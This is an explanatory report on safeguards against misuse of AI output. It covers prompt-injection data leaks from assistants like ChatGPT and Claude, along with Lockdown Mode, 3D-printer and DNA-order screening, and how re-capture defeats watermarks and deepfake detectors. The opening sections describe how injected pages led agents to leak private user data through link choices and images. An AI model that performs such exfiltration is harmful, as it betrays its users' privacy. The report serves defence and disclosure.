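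Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement but says it still allows small leaks, because an agent's choice of public page can itself reveal something. For example, an assistant might open one public page if Maria has a hospital appointment and another if she doesn't. Whoever runs both pages can learn the answer, although neither address contains anything private. A single choice among 1,000 pages conveys about 10 bits of information, or roughly two letters. Stealing a long document this way would take many requests, but one is enough when an attacker needs only a yes or no.

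To limit this, Rehberger suggests that the system keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refuse to request the same address twice in a session. He hadn't tested whether OpenAI already does either. He also worries that developers may not apply the check everywhere, since an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. The check also doesn't stop the prompt injection itself, which can still distort an answer.

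Anthropic applies a related rule to Claude, whose fetching tool can open an address that the user typed or that a web search returned, but not one that Claude made up. Until recently, the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, had used that permission to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Claude hadn't made up any of the addresses, but the test site offered many links, and its owner could learn something from which ones Claude followed. Anthropic has since withdrawn the permission.

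Paul's demonstration relied on the same kind of leak that Rehberger describes. OpenAI's rule should make this kind of leak harder, because a site's owner would first have to get all the necessary pages into the index. Such leaks are still possible, since a large website may already have thousands of indexed pages.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle sensitive information. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare customers, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. This should close the small leak too, at least for browsing, because a site's owner can't see which stored pages ChatGPT reads.

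This protection limits what users can do with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing, and ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers. It can't download files for analysis, do deep research or work as an agent. People with personal accounts also lose the connected finance and shopping features. They can still upload their own files and generate images, and they can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

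Lockdown Mode leaves some routes open, and OpenAI says it can't guarantee there will be no leaks. The mode doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them to be especially careful with apps that let ChatGPT write something that an outsider might see, such as a comment or a calendar entry. Data can leave that way without ChatGPT fetching any address.

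Willison (2026) approves of the design because it uses fixed limits, which an attacker can't override with a prompt as they might an AI model's safeguards. He also infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker. That seems fair given the gaps Rehberger describes, although the ordinary settings do include the public-address rule.

OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, says the loss of features is worthwhile for people whose identity or work puts them at higher risk. This is reasonable for a company director who expects to be a target. Maria probably doesn't expect to be one, so she is unlikely to turn the setting on, even though her hospital appointment is as private as anything in the director's inbox.

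### Making output safe for where it will be used

Web developers had to deal with text that triggers actions long before they had language models. Suppose a visitor signs an online guestbook as "<b>Ann</b>". A browser treats the parts in angle brackets as formatting and displays Ann in bold. With different text in the brackets, it might load an image or run a program. To show the name exactly as Ann typed it, the site has to replace each angle bracket with a code that the browser simply displays as a bracket.

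Replacing angle brackets won't protect a database, because an apostrophe can mark the end of a piece of text in a database command. A name like O'Brien may break a badly built command, and a malicious name may change what the command does. The usual solution is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database treats the name as data whatever characters it contains.

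Developers therefore need to make text safe for the place where a program will use it. They can't do this once for every purpose, because a character that is harmless on a web page may have a special meaning in a database. A check run when the text leaves the model often lacks the information to do this, since the same answer might go to a browser, a spreadsheet or a command line.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, applies this principle to AI in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It advises developers to treat the model like any other user and not to trust its output merely because it comes from their own system. It also recommends encoding the model's answers for web pages, using parameterised queries for databases, restricting what a browser can load, and logging the model's outputs to look for unusual patterns.

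This advice is more hopeful than David C's view of prompt injection, because browsers and databases, unlike language models, can keep instructions and data apart. Even if a developer can't stop a model from following hidden instructions, they can stop a database from treating the model's answer as a command. Labels that follow private data through a system could add another limit by recording which parts of an answer came from a confidential source.

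Link previews are hard to handle with the older methods because Maria's reply is plain text, with no formatting to disarm. A correctly encoded web page would display it safely, but the messaging app looks for addresses in plain text and fetches them. An agent's developer has to know about that feature to protect against it.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of AI risks in August. Invicti, a company that sells security testing, says in its summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), that the entry on output handling now explicitly covers displays that fetch outside material automatically. The entry also fell from fifth place to tenth, which Invicti attributes to other risks becoming more urgent. The fall is weak evidence that the danger has shrunk, because the list ranks risks against each other and three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote.

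A developer may secure one place where output is displayed but overlook another. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. When the user opened one of these emails, the images in it could leak data.

PromptArmor found a similar gap in the website where developers manage apps built on OpenAI's models. Some developers had prevented their apps from loading images in the model's answers, but the site's log viewer could still load them. In PromptArmor's scenario, data leaks when a developer opens an answer flagged for review, because the log viewer then sends the image request that the app had blocked.

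## Files that become physical objects

Many colour copiers contain software that recognises currency and will refuse to copy a £20 note, but an office printer will print the parcel notice without checking its text. Printing is the last point at which a program can stop the copy. Any signed record that AI made the file stays on the computer, not on the paper copy.

Some legislators want similar checks for more dangerous objects. New York and California passed laws in 2026 that could require 3D printers to block gun parts. Many companies that make DNA to order already check each order against lists of dangerous sequences.

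An AI company's exit check is poorly suited to judging designs like these. A language model can describe a pipe fitting as a short program that lists cylinders, holes and measurements, or write a protein as a string of letters. A classifier trained on threats and insults would recognise little in either, though the user's request may reveal what the design is for. A check at the end of the path can at least examine the final design, whether a person or an AI made it.

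| | Banknotes | 3D-printed gun parts | DNA made to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check recognises | Marks that central banks put in the artwork | Shapes that resemble known gun parts | Sequences that resemble those of dangerous organisms and toxins |
| Who runs it | Makers of copiers, printers and image software | The maker of the printer or of the software that prepares the file | The company that receives the order |
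| What happens when the item is new | The central bank adds the marks before issuing the note | Someone adds the design to a library, or software judges its shape | Someone updates the database, or software infers what the sequence does |

### Banknotes come with a label

In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that a colour copier rejected banknotes because of a pattern of five small rings. He called the pattern the EURion constellation because it appears on euro notes and looks a little like the stars of Orion. Many notes disguise the rings as decoration, such as the zeros in the tiny yellow 20s scattered on the American $20 note.

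Copier makers keep their exact method secret, but the software could work by finding small rings in the scan and measuring the distances between their centres. Turning the note doesn't change those distances, and enlarging it multiplies them all by the same amount, so their ratios stay the same. Ordinary documents rarely contain five rings with exactly the right spacing, so there should be few false alarms.

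Image-editing programs detect banknotes differently. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which represents more than 30 central banks and note printers, supplies detection software that companies can build into their products. Adobe included it in Photoshop CS, released in 2003, and acknowledged this in January 2004, after users had noticed. Steven Murdoch, then also at Cambridge, examined the program and found that its detection didn't depend on the rings. It seems to detect a digital watermark, a faint pattern spread through the artwork that people don't notice.

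There are few protected designs, and each stays in use for years. If 35 central banks each issue six kinds of note, there are only 210 designs. A copier doesn't even need pictures of them, because the same rings can appear on every note. If a central bank puts the rings on a new note, a ten-year-old copier can recognise the note on its first day in circulation without an update.

These checks only work on notes that carry the rings. The American $1 note doesn't have them, presumably because few people would bother to forge it. The central banks don't appear to publish a detection rate, so it's hard to say how many copies the checks prevent. The checks were only meant to stop casual counterfeiting, and a shopkeeper can still look for the hologram or feel for the raised ink.

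AI image generators don't make it much easier to get forged banknotes past checks for protective marks. A forged note has to look like a real one, so the forger can't generate many different designs and use whichever passes. A generator that garbles the protective marks will probably garble other fine details too, although a bad forgery may still fool someone in poor light.

### How a 3D printer receives a design

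A gun part isn't labeled as one, and a 3D printer has little information about what it is making. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 2047* (2026), describes the usual process. A person starts with a digital model of the object. A slicer program cuts the model into thin horizontal layers and converts them into code, which the printer's firmware (its built-in software) turns into movements.

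That code consists of instructions such as "move from one point to another while pushing out plastic." The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of a simple rectangular part whose file is 173,490 lines long. None of those lines contains the part's name or purpose. A program would have to rebuild the part's shape from the movements to find out what it is.

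Checking a 3D model is easier before it is sliced, because the slicer has the whole shape and usually runs on an ordinary computer with plenty of memory. But someone can use a different slicer, so the printer must also reject files from unapproved slicers. An earlier version of the California bill allowed this arrangement and also a check in the printer's firmware. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, adds the plastic as a third place to intervene.

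### What New York, California and Washington passed

None of the three states yet requires 3D printers to block gun parts. New York came closest when its governor signed the measure on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026), but the duty on sellers depends on several later steps.

The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) sets out those steps. Officials must convene a working group within 90 days of the section taking effect. The group has a year to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. The sales ban in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) begins a year after the rules. If the 90 days began when the governor signed the budget and every step takes the full time allowed, the ban starts around the end of May 2029.

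The ban may never take effect, because if the working group decides that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group changes its mind. If the ban takes effect, gun industry members who break it face a civil penalty of $5,000 for each product. The law also covers machines that carve an object out of a block, and it exempts buyers who have both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, once the attorney general approves the sale. New York's separate criminal laws against making guns with 3D printers took effect much sooner, on 25 August 2026, according to the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect August 2026* (2026).

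California's AB 2047 became law on 26 September 2026, but its sales ban depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes industrial standards. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard demonstrates that blocking is feasible, the department gets 24 months to write its own requirements, and the ban follows a year after that. A standard published just before the final deadline of 1 July 2029 could therefore lead to a ban in mid-2032. If there is no standard by then, the department can stop checking and the ban never begins.

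*California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), published by Fabbaloo, a trade site that opposed the bill, reported in August that ASTM had nothing of the kind. The site's editor speculates that senators wanted to vote for a popular bill while leaving someone else to kill it. The amendments did remove nearly everything specific. Earlier drafts set dates in 2028 and 2029, a list of approved printers and a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. They also required standards for acceptable rates of misses and false alarms, but barred the state from requiring detectors to catch everything.

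Washington considered two similarly numbered bills. HB 2321 would have required blocking technology from July 2027, but BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) lists it as dead on 12 March 2026. The governor signed the other, HB 2320, on 24 March. It bans people from using printers and milling machines to make guns without the proper licence and regulates the digital designs, but it doesn't require printers to check anything. *New 3D-printed gun legislation may place restrictions on what users can print* (2026), in the student newspaper The Western Front, gives 1 July as the date the law took effect.

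### Can software recognise a gun part?

Supporters of blocking say the technology is ready. *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, an Associated Press report (Lieb, 2026), quotes a manager at Physna, which develops software for searching 3D shapes, calling this kind of search "mature". An engineering professor in the same article compares it to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph.

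One simple way to compare shapes is to pick thousands of random pairs of points on an object's surface and record the distance between each pair. A long thin tube gives a different spread of distances than a ball does. Rotating the object or saving it in another file format doesn't change the result. Software can then compare the spread with those of known gun parts and flag anything above a chosen level of similarity.

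This should catch an exact copy of a popular design, and probably a copy with a few scratches or a logo added. New York's law allows the state to build a library for this purpose, including scans of guns that police have seized. Commercial products already exist. *Daring AM Software Advances Aim to Curb Illegal 3D Printing of Firearms* describes one, 3D GUN'T, which compares models with a database of gun components and uses AI to look for new or modified designs. It can also run in the printer's firmware, so the check works offline.

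The opponents' best argument is that harmless objects can look like gun parts. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that some pipes do, and that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble an auto sear, a part that makes a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. Fabbaloo makes the same point about a gun barrel and a tube. The law may treat two nearly identical shapes differently because their makers intend different uses, which no one can determine from the shape alone.

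Gun parts are presumably rare among prints, so even a very accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. If one print in 10,000 is a gun part, and software catches 99% of gun parts but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else, about 99 of every 100 prints it blocks will not be gun parts. These rates are invented, because neither supporters nor opponents offer independent measurements. A detector that blocked only close matches to known designs might raise far fewer false alarms but miss more new guns.

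EFF also argues that many printers don't have enough computing power to rebuild an object from its code. They would have to upload every print to an online service, which would seriously reduce privacy for someone printing an unreleased product or a medical device. "Impossible" is probably too strong, since 3D GUN'T is supposed to work offline. A check in the slicer avoids much of the problem, but the printer then has to verify that an approved slicer made the file, for example by checking a digital signature.

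Anyone can change an open-source slicer or the open-source firmware that runs many hobby printers, so an owner could remove the check. A signature requirement prevents that only if the owner can't replace the firmware either. The requirement would then also stop a school from fixing a bug in its own printers, or from using them after the manufacturer goes out of business. An earlier California draft tried to accommodate open-source designs if they were at least as hard to defeat. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026) nevertheless lists the Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy among the opponents.

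EFF notes that people can also avoid the check by using an old printer or building one from common parts. Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb the idea is "not going to work", though his association supports the legislation.

Still, a check can be useful without stopping everyone. Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group behind the California bill, points to cases of teenagers printing guns in their bedrooms. A library of known designs might stop a teenager who downloads a well-known file and sends it to a cheap new printer. EFF replies that skilled designers will publish altered versions, which beginners can download as easily. The check's usefulness therefore depends largely on how quickly someone updates the library and whether printers receive the updates.

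Nobody in this debate has measured the effect of AI-made designs. The US Justice Department counted nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, but Lieb notes that the count doesn't even separate 3D-printed guns from other homemade ones.

### DNA made to order

Biologists usually order long pieces of DNA from a company. They send a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the company makes the molecule and posts it to them. The company can inspect the order before making anything, whereas the maker of a home printer doesn't get to inspect the files its customers print.

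Screening software compares the DNA sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. Different DNA sequences can produce the same protein, so the software also translates the DNA and compares the resulting protein. A specialist then reviews any close match. The company can also ask who the customer is and why a laboratory needs the material, since a customer such as a vaccine researcher may have a legitimate reason to order it.

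Until recently, sequence similarity was a fairly good guide to danger. Natural proteins with the same function are often related, so their sequences tend to be similar. AI design software weakens this link between function and sequence because it can propose a protein with a similar shape but a rather different sequence.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, October 2025) tested whether screening tools could detect proteins of concern after AI had redesigned them. The team, led by researchers at Microsoft, used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 such proteins on a computer, then ran them through four screening tools. The tools recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones, and the weakest tool flagged only about 23% of the variants.

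The researchers warned the companies behind the tools before publishing and worked with them on improvements. Afterwards, the tools flagged about 72% of all variants on average, and about 97% of those that computer predictions rated most likely to work like the original.

The 23% and 97% figures can't be read as a rise, because the first is for one tool on all the variants and the second is an average across tools on a selected group. The selection is reasonable, since a broken toxin isn't dangerous and a tool that flags every broken relative of a toxin will also delay honest research. But the 97% figure is only as reliable as the predictions used to choose which variants to count.

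All of this work was computational. Nobody made the redesigned proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova and colleagues, 2025), a related laboratory study, gives some reassurance. The researchers made redesigned versions of harmless proteins and measured whether they still worked. They concluded that the design software of the time couldn't reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity and escaped screening, though the software has presumably improved since.

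The *Science* paper also left out some of its data and methods, because variants that had passed screening could help people who want to misuse them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, controls access to the material. Applicants must say who they are and why they want it, and the conditions are stricter for more sensitive material. These restrictions make the results harder for outsiders to check, but toolmakers needed the data to fix the problem, and publishing everything would have undone part of the benefit.

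### Whether companies have to screen

DNA screening began largely as a voluntary practice, and legal requirements are still incomplete. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but it didn't require every seller to do so. An executive order of May 2025 instructed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement.

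At the start of 2026, no federal law required all American DNA companies to screen their orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill early that year that would require this.

The European Union was in a similar position. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that includes screening duties for companies selling synthetic DNA. A Commission proposal isn't binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, and businesses normally then get time to prepare.

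Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a commercial disadvantage. They pay specialists to review flagged orders and sometimes turn away customers, who can then try a cheaper competitor. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage within one market, but not against sellers abroad.

### Matching a list and judging what a design does

All three checks involve matching, which can be more or less strict. The strictest kind calculates a fingerprint of a file and compares it with fingerprints on a list. It almost never flags the wrong file, but moving one corner of a design even slightly changes the fingerprint completely. Similarity matching tolerates such changes but flags more harmless designs.

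To judge function, software has to predict whether a shape would hold pressure as part of a gun, or whether a protein would poison a cell, even if nobody has seen the design before. Good enough predictions would solve the problem of new designs. Predictions for proteins are improving quickly, but whether a gun part would work may depend on its material and on other pieces that the owner prints later or buys in a hardware shop.

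Even a perfect prediction of what an object can do wouldn't always show whether to let someone make it, because dangerous-looking objects can have legitimate uses. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, but doctors use it to treat muscle spasms. A plastic copy of a rifle may be a film prop. In such cases, the check also requires information about the customer. A DNA company can ask for it, but when someone uses a 3D printer in their garage, there is nobody to ask.

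A library of known designs works well when new designs are slow to make. If enthusiasts spend months developing a printable gun and then share it widely, someone can add it to the library soon after it appears. But if an AI system can make a thousand working variants in an afternoon, adding them one by one will never keep the library up to date. The Wittmann study shows that software can already generate this many candidate proteins, but not that they work. There is no comparable study for gun parts.

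However, a design can change only so much and still work. A gun part has to fit the parts around it, and a toxin has to act on its target. A detector can concentrate on the features a design needs in order to work and ignore the rest. This approach falls between matching a list and judging function, and it seems more realistic than predicting from scratch what any object is for.

It also matters whether anyone notices repeated attempts. If a tool catches 97% of working variants, on average three of every 100 get through. But if a customer sent 100 of them to one company, the company would flag about 97 orders under the same name and could stop selling to that customer long before the hundredth. An offline printer could reject 97 files without anyone else finding out. Repeated attempts could also go unnoticed on the small machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA, unless the manufacturer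 builds in screening and a way to report what it blocks.

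## Photographs, scans and re-recordings

Once the parcel notice is on paper, anyone with a phone can photograph it and turn it back into a file. This is a form of re-capture, as are photographing a screen, scanning a page and recording a loudspeaker. Later checks may then catch the notice, because an OCR filter can usually read a clear photograph of it. But re-capture can also destroy the evidence that AI made the original.

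That evidence matters most when someone needs to know whether a picture is genuine. For example, a customer seeking a refund from a courier might display an AI-made picture of a crushed parcel on a laptop, photograph the screen, and send the courier the photograph. The picture contains nothing harmful for a content filter to detect, so the courier needs to know where it came from.

### What the camera changes

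When a phone photographs a picture on a screen, its camera captures only the light from the screen. Nothing stored alongside the picture in the original file carries over to the new one, which instead records details such as the phone's model and the time.

Photographing a screen also changes the picture. The camera's sensor has its own grid of pixels, and each one records a blend of neighbouring screen pixels, which averages out fine detail. The lens adds blur, a tilted phone stretches one side of the picture, and the sensor adds noise. Photographs of screens often show moiré, faint bands that appear where two grids overlap. If part of the picture spans 1,000 rows of screen pixels but only 980 rows of sensor pixels, the grids move in and out of alignment 20 times, producing about 20 bands.

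Sound changes in a similar way when it is played aloud and re-recorded. A small loudspeaker weakens the low notes, the microphone adds hiss, and echoes arrive from the walls a few thousandths of a second later.

### Signed records

The main standard for signed records, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) traces the standard to 2021, when six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began working on it together. A record can list the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it or the AI system that generated it.

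When an AI company's software makes a picture, it calculates a fingerprint of the picture's data and includes that fingerprint in a statement about the picture's origin. The company signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes even one pixel, the fingerprint no longer matches the picture.

The signature reveals changes, but it doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record. The courier can't tell a picture that lost its record from one that never had one. Copying the old record into the new photograph wouldn't help, because re-capture changes nearly every pixel, so the fingerprint wouldn't match. People can also lose the record by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that one ordinary way of saving a video from OpenAI's Sora preserved its record and another didn't.

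Some cameras sign the pictures they take. If the customer's phone did this, the photograph of the laptop would have a valid record with the correct phone and time. The courier would still be wrong to conclude that a crushed parcel had been in front of the lens.

### Watermarks in the signal

A watermark, like the one Photoshop seems to look for in banknotes, is part of the picture or sound itself. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that it therefore persists through recompression, format changes and loss of metadata.

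A simplified version of the mark shows why it may also survive being photographed. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, and a secret key randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each. On a scale of 256 brightness steps, the generator makes a pixel one step brighter if its key is +1 and one step darker if its key is −1, a change nobody will notice. To find the mark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from every pixel, multiplies each result by the pixel's key and averages the products.

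In an unmarked picture, the products nearly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, chance moves the average away from zero by about 50 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.05. In a marked picture the average is about 1, 20 times larger. If re-capture removed three-quarters of the mark's strength, the average would still be 0.25, five times what chance typically produces.

The watermark detector fails if the photograph is misaligned by even one pixel, because it then multiplies every pixel by its neighbour's key and the average falls back to around zero. The detector therefore has to undo the tilt and scaling first, or use a pattern that tolerates them.

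In 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an early demonstration that a message hidden in a picture can be read from a real photograph of a print or screen. Their system, StegaStamp, used one neural network to hide the message and another to read it. They trained the two together on simulated blur, tilt, colour changes and noise. The result does not establish how well today's commercial watermarks survive being printed or displayed and then photographed.

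SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known of these watermarks. AI Productivity reports that OpenAI announced wider use of SynthID and Content Credentials in May 2026, along with a public tool for checking files. Seven months earlier, the Post had found that Google and OpenAI didn't let the public use their watermark detectors. Meta reportedly watermarks its AI images and video, but *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that the company hasn't publicly documented how.

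### Using a watermark to find a lost record

A watermark can hold very little information. StegaStamp's message was 56 bits long, about seven letters, while a signed record may run to thousands of bytes. But 56 bits is enough for a serial number, because it allows about 72 quadrillion different ones.

The AI company can therefore store each picture's full record in a database and put only the serial number in the watermark. When the courier uploads the photograph of the laptop, the company's tool reads the number, looks up the record and reports that AI made the picture in March. California's marking law allows this, since a hidden mark may provide its details through a link to a permanent website.

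The tool should also compare the photograph with a stored copy or fingerprint of the original. Otherwise someone could copy a watermark from an AI picture onto a genuine photograph, and the look-up would wrongly label the photograph as AI-made. The database has to stay online for years, and storing a record of every picture reduces privacy.

A picture's metadata and watermark can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions* describes pictures in which this happens after ordinary editing. Someone checking both would have to decide which to believe, and a tool that checked only the metadata wouldn't reveal the conflict.

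### Guessing from the picture

If the courier finds no mark, software can still estimate from the picture alone whether AI made it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested how well this works after re-capture. Their collection, RRDataset, has 10,000 real photographs and 10,000 AI-made pictures, mostly of subjects such as wars, disasters and medicine. The team scanned colour prints of about a quarter of the pictures and photographed the rest from colour prints, screens or projections, in roughly equal shares.

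They treated the real photographs the same way, so a detector couldn't do well just by spotting moiré. They then tested 17 specialised detectors and 10 general models that can answer questions about pictures. The table shows a selection.

| Detector | AI pictures recognised: original | AI pictures recognised: re-captured | Real photos wrongly flagged: original | Real photos wrongly flagged: re-captured |
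|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5% | 64.3% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 76.0% | 21.1% | 16.9% |
| GramNet | 81.3% | 79.5% | 25.4% | 38.0% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 2.3% | 11.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 69.2% | 7.3% | 23.1% |

Sixteen of the 17 specialised detectors recognised fewer AI pictures after re-capture. SAFE, the best of them on original files, became nearly useless. AIDE was more stable. Li and colleagues attribute this to its use of features that describe what a picture shows, since a camera leaves those largely intact. But AIDE wrongly flags about one real photograph in six, which is a lot for a courier with thousands of honest customers.

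DIRE shows why tests on compressed files are a poor guide to detection after re-capture. The team also sent every picture through messaging and social media apps two to six times, and DIRE recognised 90.3% of the AI pictures afterwards, slightly more than before. DIRE has an image generator redraw a picture and measures the difference, which tends to be smaller if a generator made the original. A photograph of a screen contains lens blur and sensor noise that the generator presumably can't redraw, so the AI picture starts to resemble a real photograph.

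These results combine all four methods, so a flat scan may be much easier to judge than a photograph of a projector screen. The image generators date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models. But *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) reports that re-capture also reduced the accuracy of its newer, specialised detector, from 76.7% to 45.4% on RRDataset's AI pictures.

People also got worse at recognising re-captured AI pictures, but improved after seeing a couple of examples. Among participants who judged everyday scenes, the share of AI pictures they recognised fell from 65% for originals to 42% for re-captured ones, then rose to 63% after the examples. For wars, disasters and similar subjects, people recognised 29% of the re-captured AI pictures at first and 38% after the examples. Li and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4o, directing it to focus on a picture's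 content rather than the distortions. Its accuracy on re-captured pictures, real and AI-made together, rose from 73.1% to 78.6%.

### Playing a fake voice through a loudspeaker

In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent experiment with sound. They played real speech and speech from four synthetic-voice programs through loudspeakers and re-recorded it, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The resulting 132.5 hours of audio, half genuine and half fake, cover six languages.

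Their main measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives a rate of 50%.

The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% on the original files to 18.2% on the re-recordings. Given 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine clips, it would misclassify 182 of each instead of 47. The team also tested publicly available versions of six detector architectures, and this detector's architecture did best. The other five had equal error rates between 37% and 50% on the re-recordings.

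At a fixed threshold, almost all the extra mistakes after replay were missed fakes. The best detector correctly passed 98.3% of genuine speech before replay and 97.7% after, but its detection rate for XTTS v2, one of the newer voice programs, fell from 100% to 59.4%. Because false alarms barely increased, anyone tracking only those would miss the drop in detection.

Adding noise to the original files hardly affected the results, so noise doesn't explain the drop. Echo is a more likely cause. If a wall returns half of the sound 10 milliseconds late, the microphone records the direct sound plus half of what the loudspeaker played 10 milliseconds earlier. A real room adds thousands of these reflections. They mix the speech with earlier parts of itself, which could blur the small irregularities that a detector relies on, while the words stay clear.

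The team had measured each set-up's room impulse response, which captures how the room and equipment respond to a brief sound. They used these measurements to add the same echoes to the training recordings, which lowered the equal error rate on the re-recordings from 18.2% to about 11%, still more than twice the original 4.7%. The echoes came from the same collection as the test recordings, so the improvement may be smaller in rooms not used in training.

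### Watermarks in speech

An audio watermark might avoid this problem if it survived playback and re-recording, but *SoK* (2025), a comparison of audio watermarks, found that none of those it tested did so reliably.

Watermarks are much easier to detect when a file has only been compressed. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compared its own method, DeltaMark, with AudioSeal and WavMark. After heavy MP3 compression, detection rates ranged from 96.7% to 100%. Rates varied far more with neural codecs, which reduce speech to a sequence of learned codes and then regenerate the sound from them. At the lowest tested setting of the DAC codec, detectors found 96.5% of DeltaMark's watermarks, 55.2% of AudioSeal's and none of WavMark's. With another codec, TiCodec, DeltaMark had the highest detection rate of the three, at 6.9%.

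A watermark that survives MP3 compression may not survive a phone call. MP3 is designed to preserve what a listener would notice in music, while an ordinary phone call uses a speech codec and may discard everything above about 3,400 hertz, including any part of the watermark in that range. If a scammer plays a marked recording into a phone, the mark has to survive the loudspeaker, the room and the phone network. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (November 2026) reports training watermarks that withstand a wider range of codecs, but reverberation and repeated re-encoding still caused problems.

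Processing can also cause false alarms. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) passed unmarked AI speech through codecs eight times. With one codec, EnCodec, AudioSeal's detector wrongly reported its watermark in 46% to 75% of clips. Eight passes is extreme, and other detectors in the same test rarely gave false alarms. Still, a bank that rejected callers because it detected a watermark in their voices would need to know how often its detector gives false alarms on processed audio. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which covers AudioSeal's design, recommends using it to flag suspicious content, not as definitive proof.

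All of these are research watermarks, and SynthID may do better or worse.

### What platforms did with the marks

Most pictures and videos reach people through platforms, which can remove a signed record even if nobody photographs, scans or re-records the file. In October 2025 the Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credentials record, and uploaded it to eight social platforms, all of which removed the record. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which was in a description they had to open. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

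This was a single video, but the result was the same on every platform. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own some of the platforms, sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has since run a second audit, which IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, dates to March 2026. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of AI content than in the first audit, in October 2025. IPTC's summary, *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. Large gaps remained elsewhere, and Instagram recognised only some of the images from Meta's own AI.

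The Post and Indicator partly measured different things. A platform can read the record when a file arrives, show a label and then delete the record from the copy it publishes. People on that platform see the label, but anyone who downloads the video and posts it elsewhere passes on an unmarked file.

### What the law requires

Until this year, these marks were largely voluntary. The European Union and California now require AI providers to mark their output, and California will soon regulate platforms as well.

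| From | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of new generative AI systems in the EU | Mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way |
| 2 August 2026 | Providers in California with over a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in images, audio and video, and offer a free checking tool |
| 30 September 2026 | Providers in California of any size, with limited exemptions | Meet a revised version of the same duties |
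| 2 December 2026 | Providers whose systems were on the EU market before August | Meet the EU marking duty |
| 1 January 2027 | Large platforms in California | Detect origin data, show it to users and let them inspect it |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites in California that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer systems that don't mark their output |

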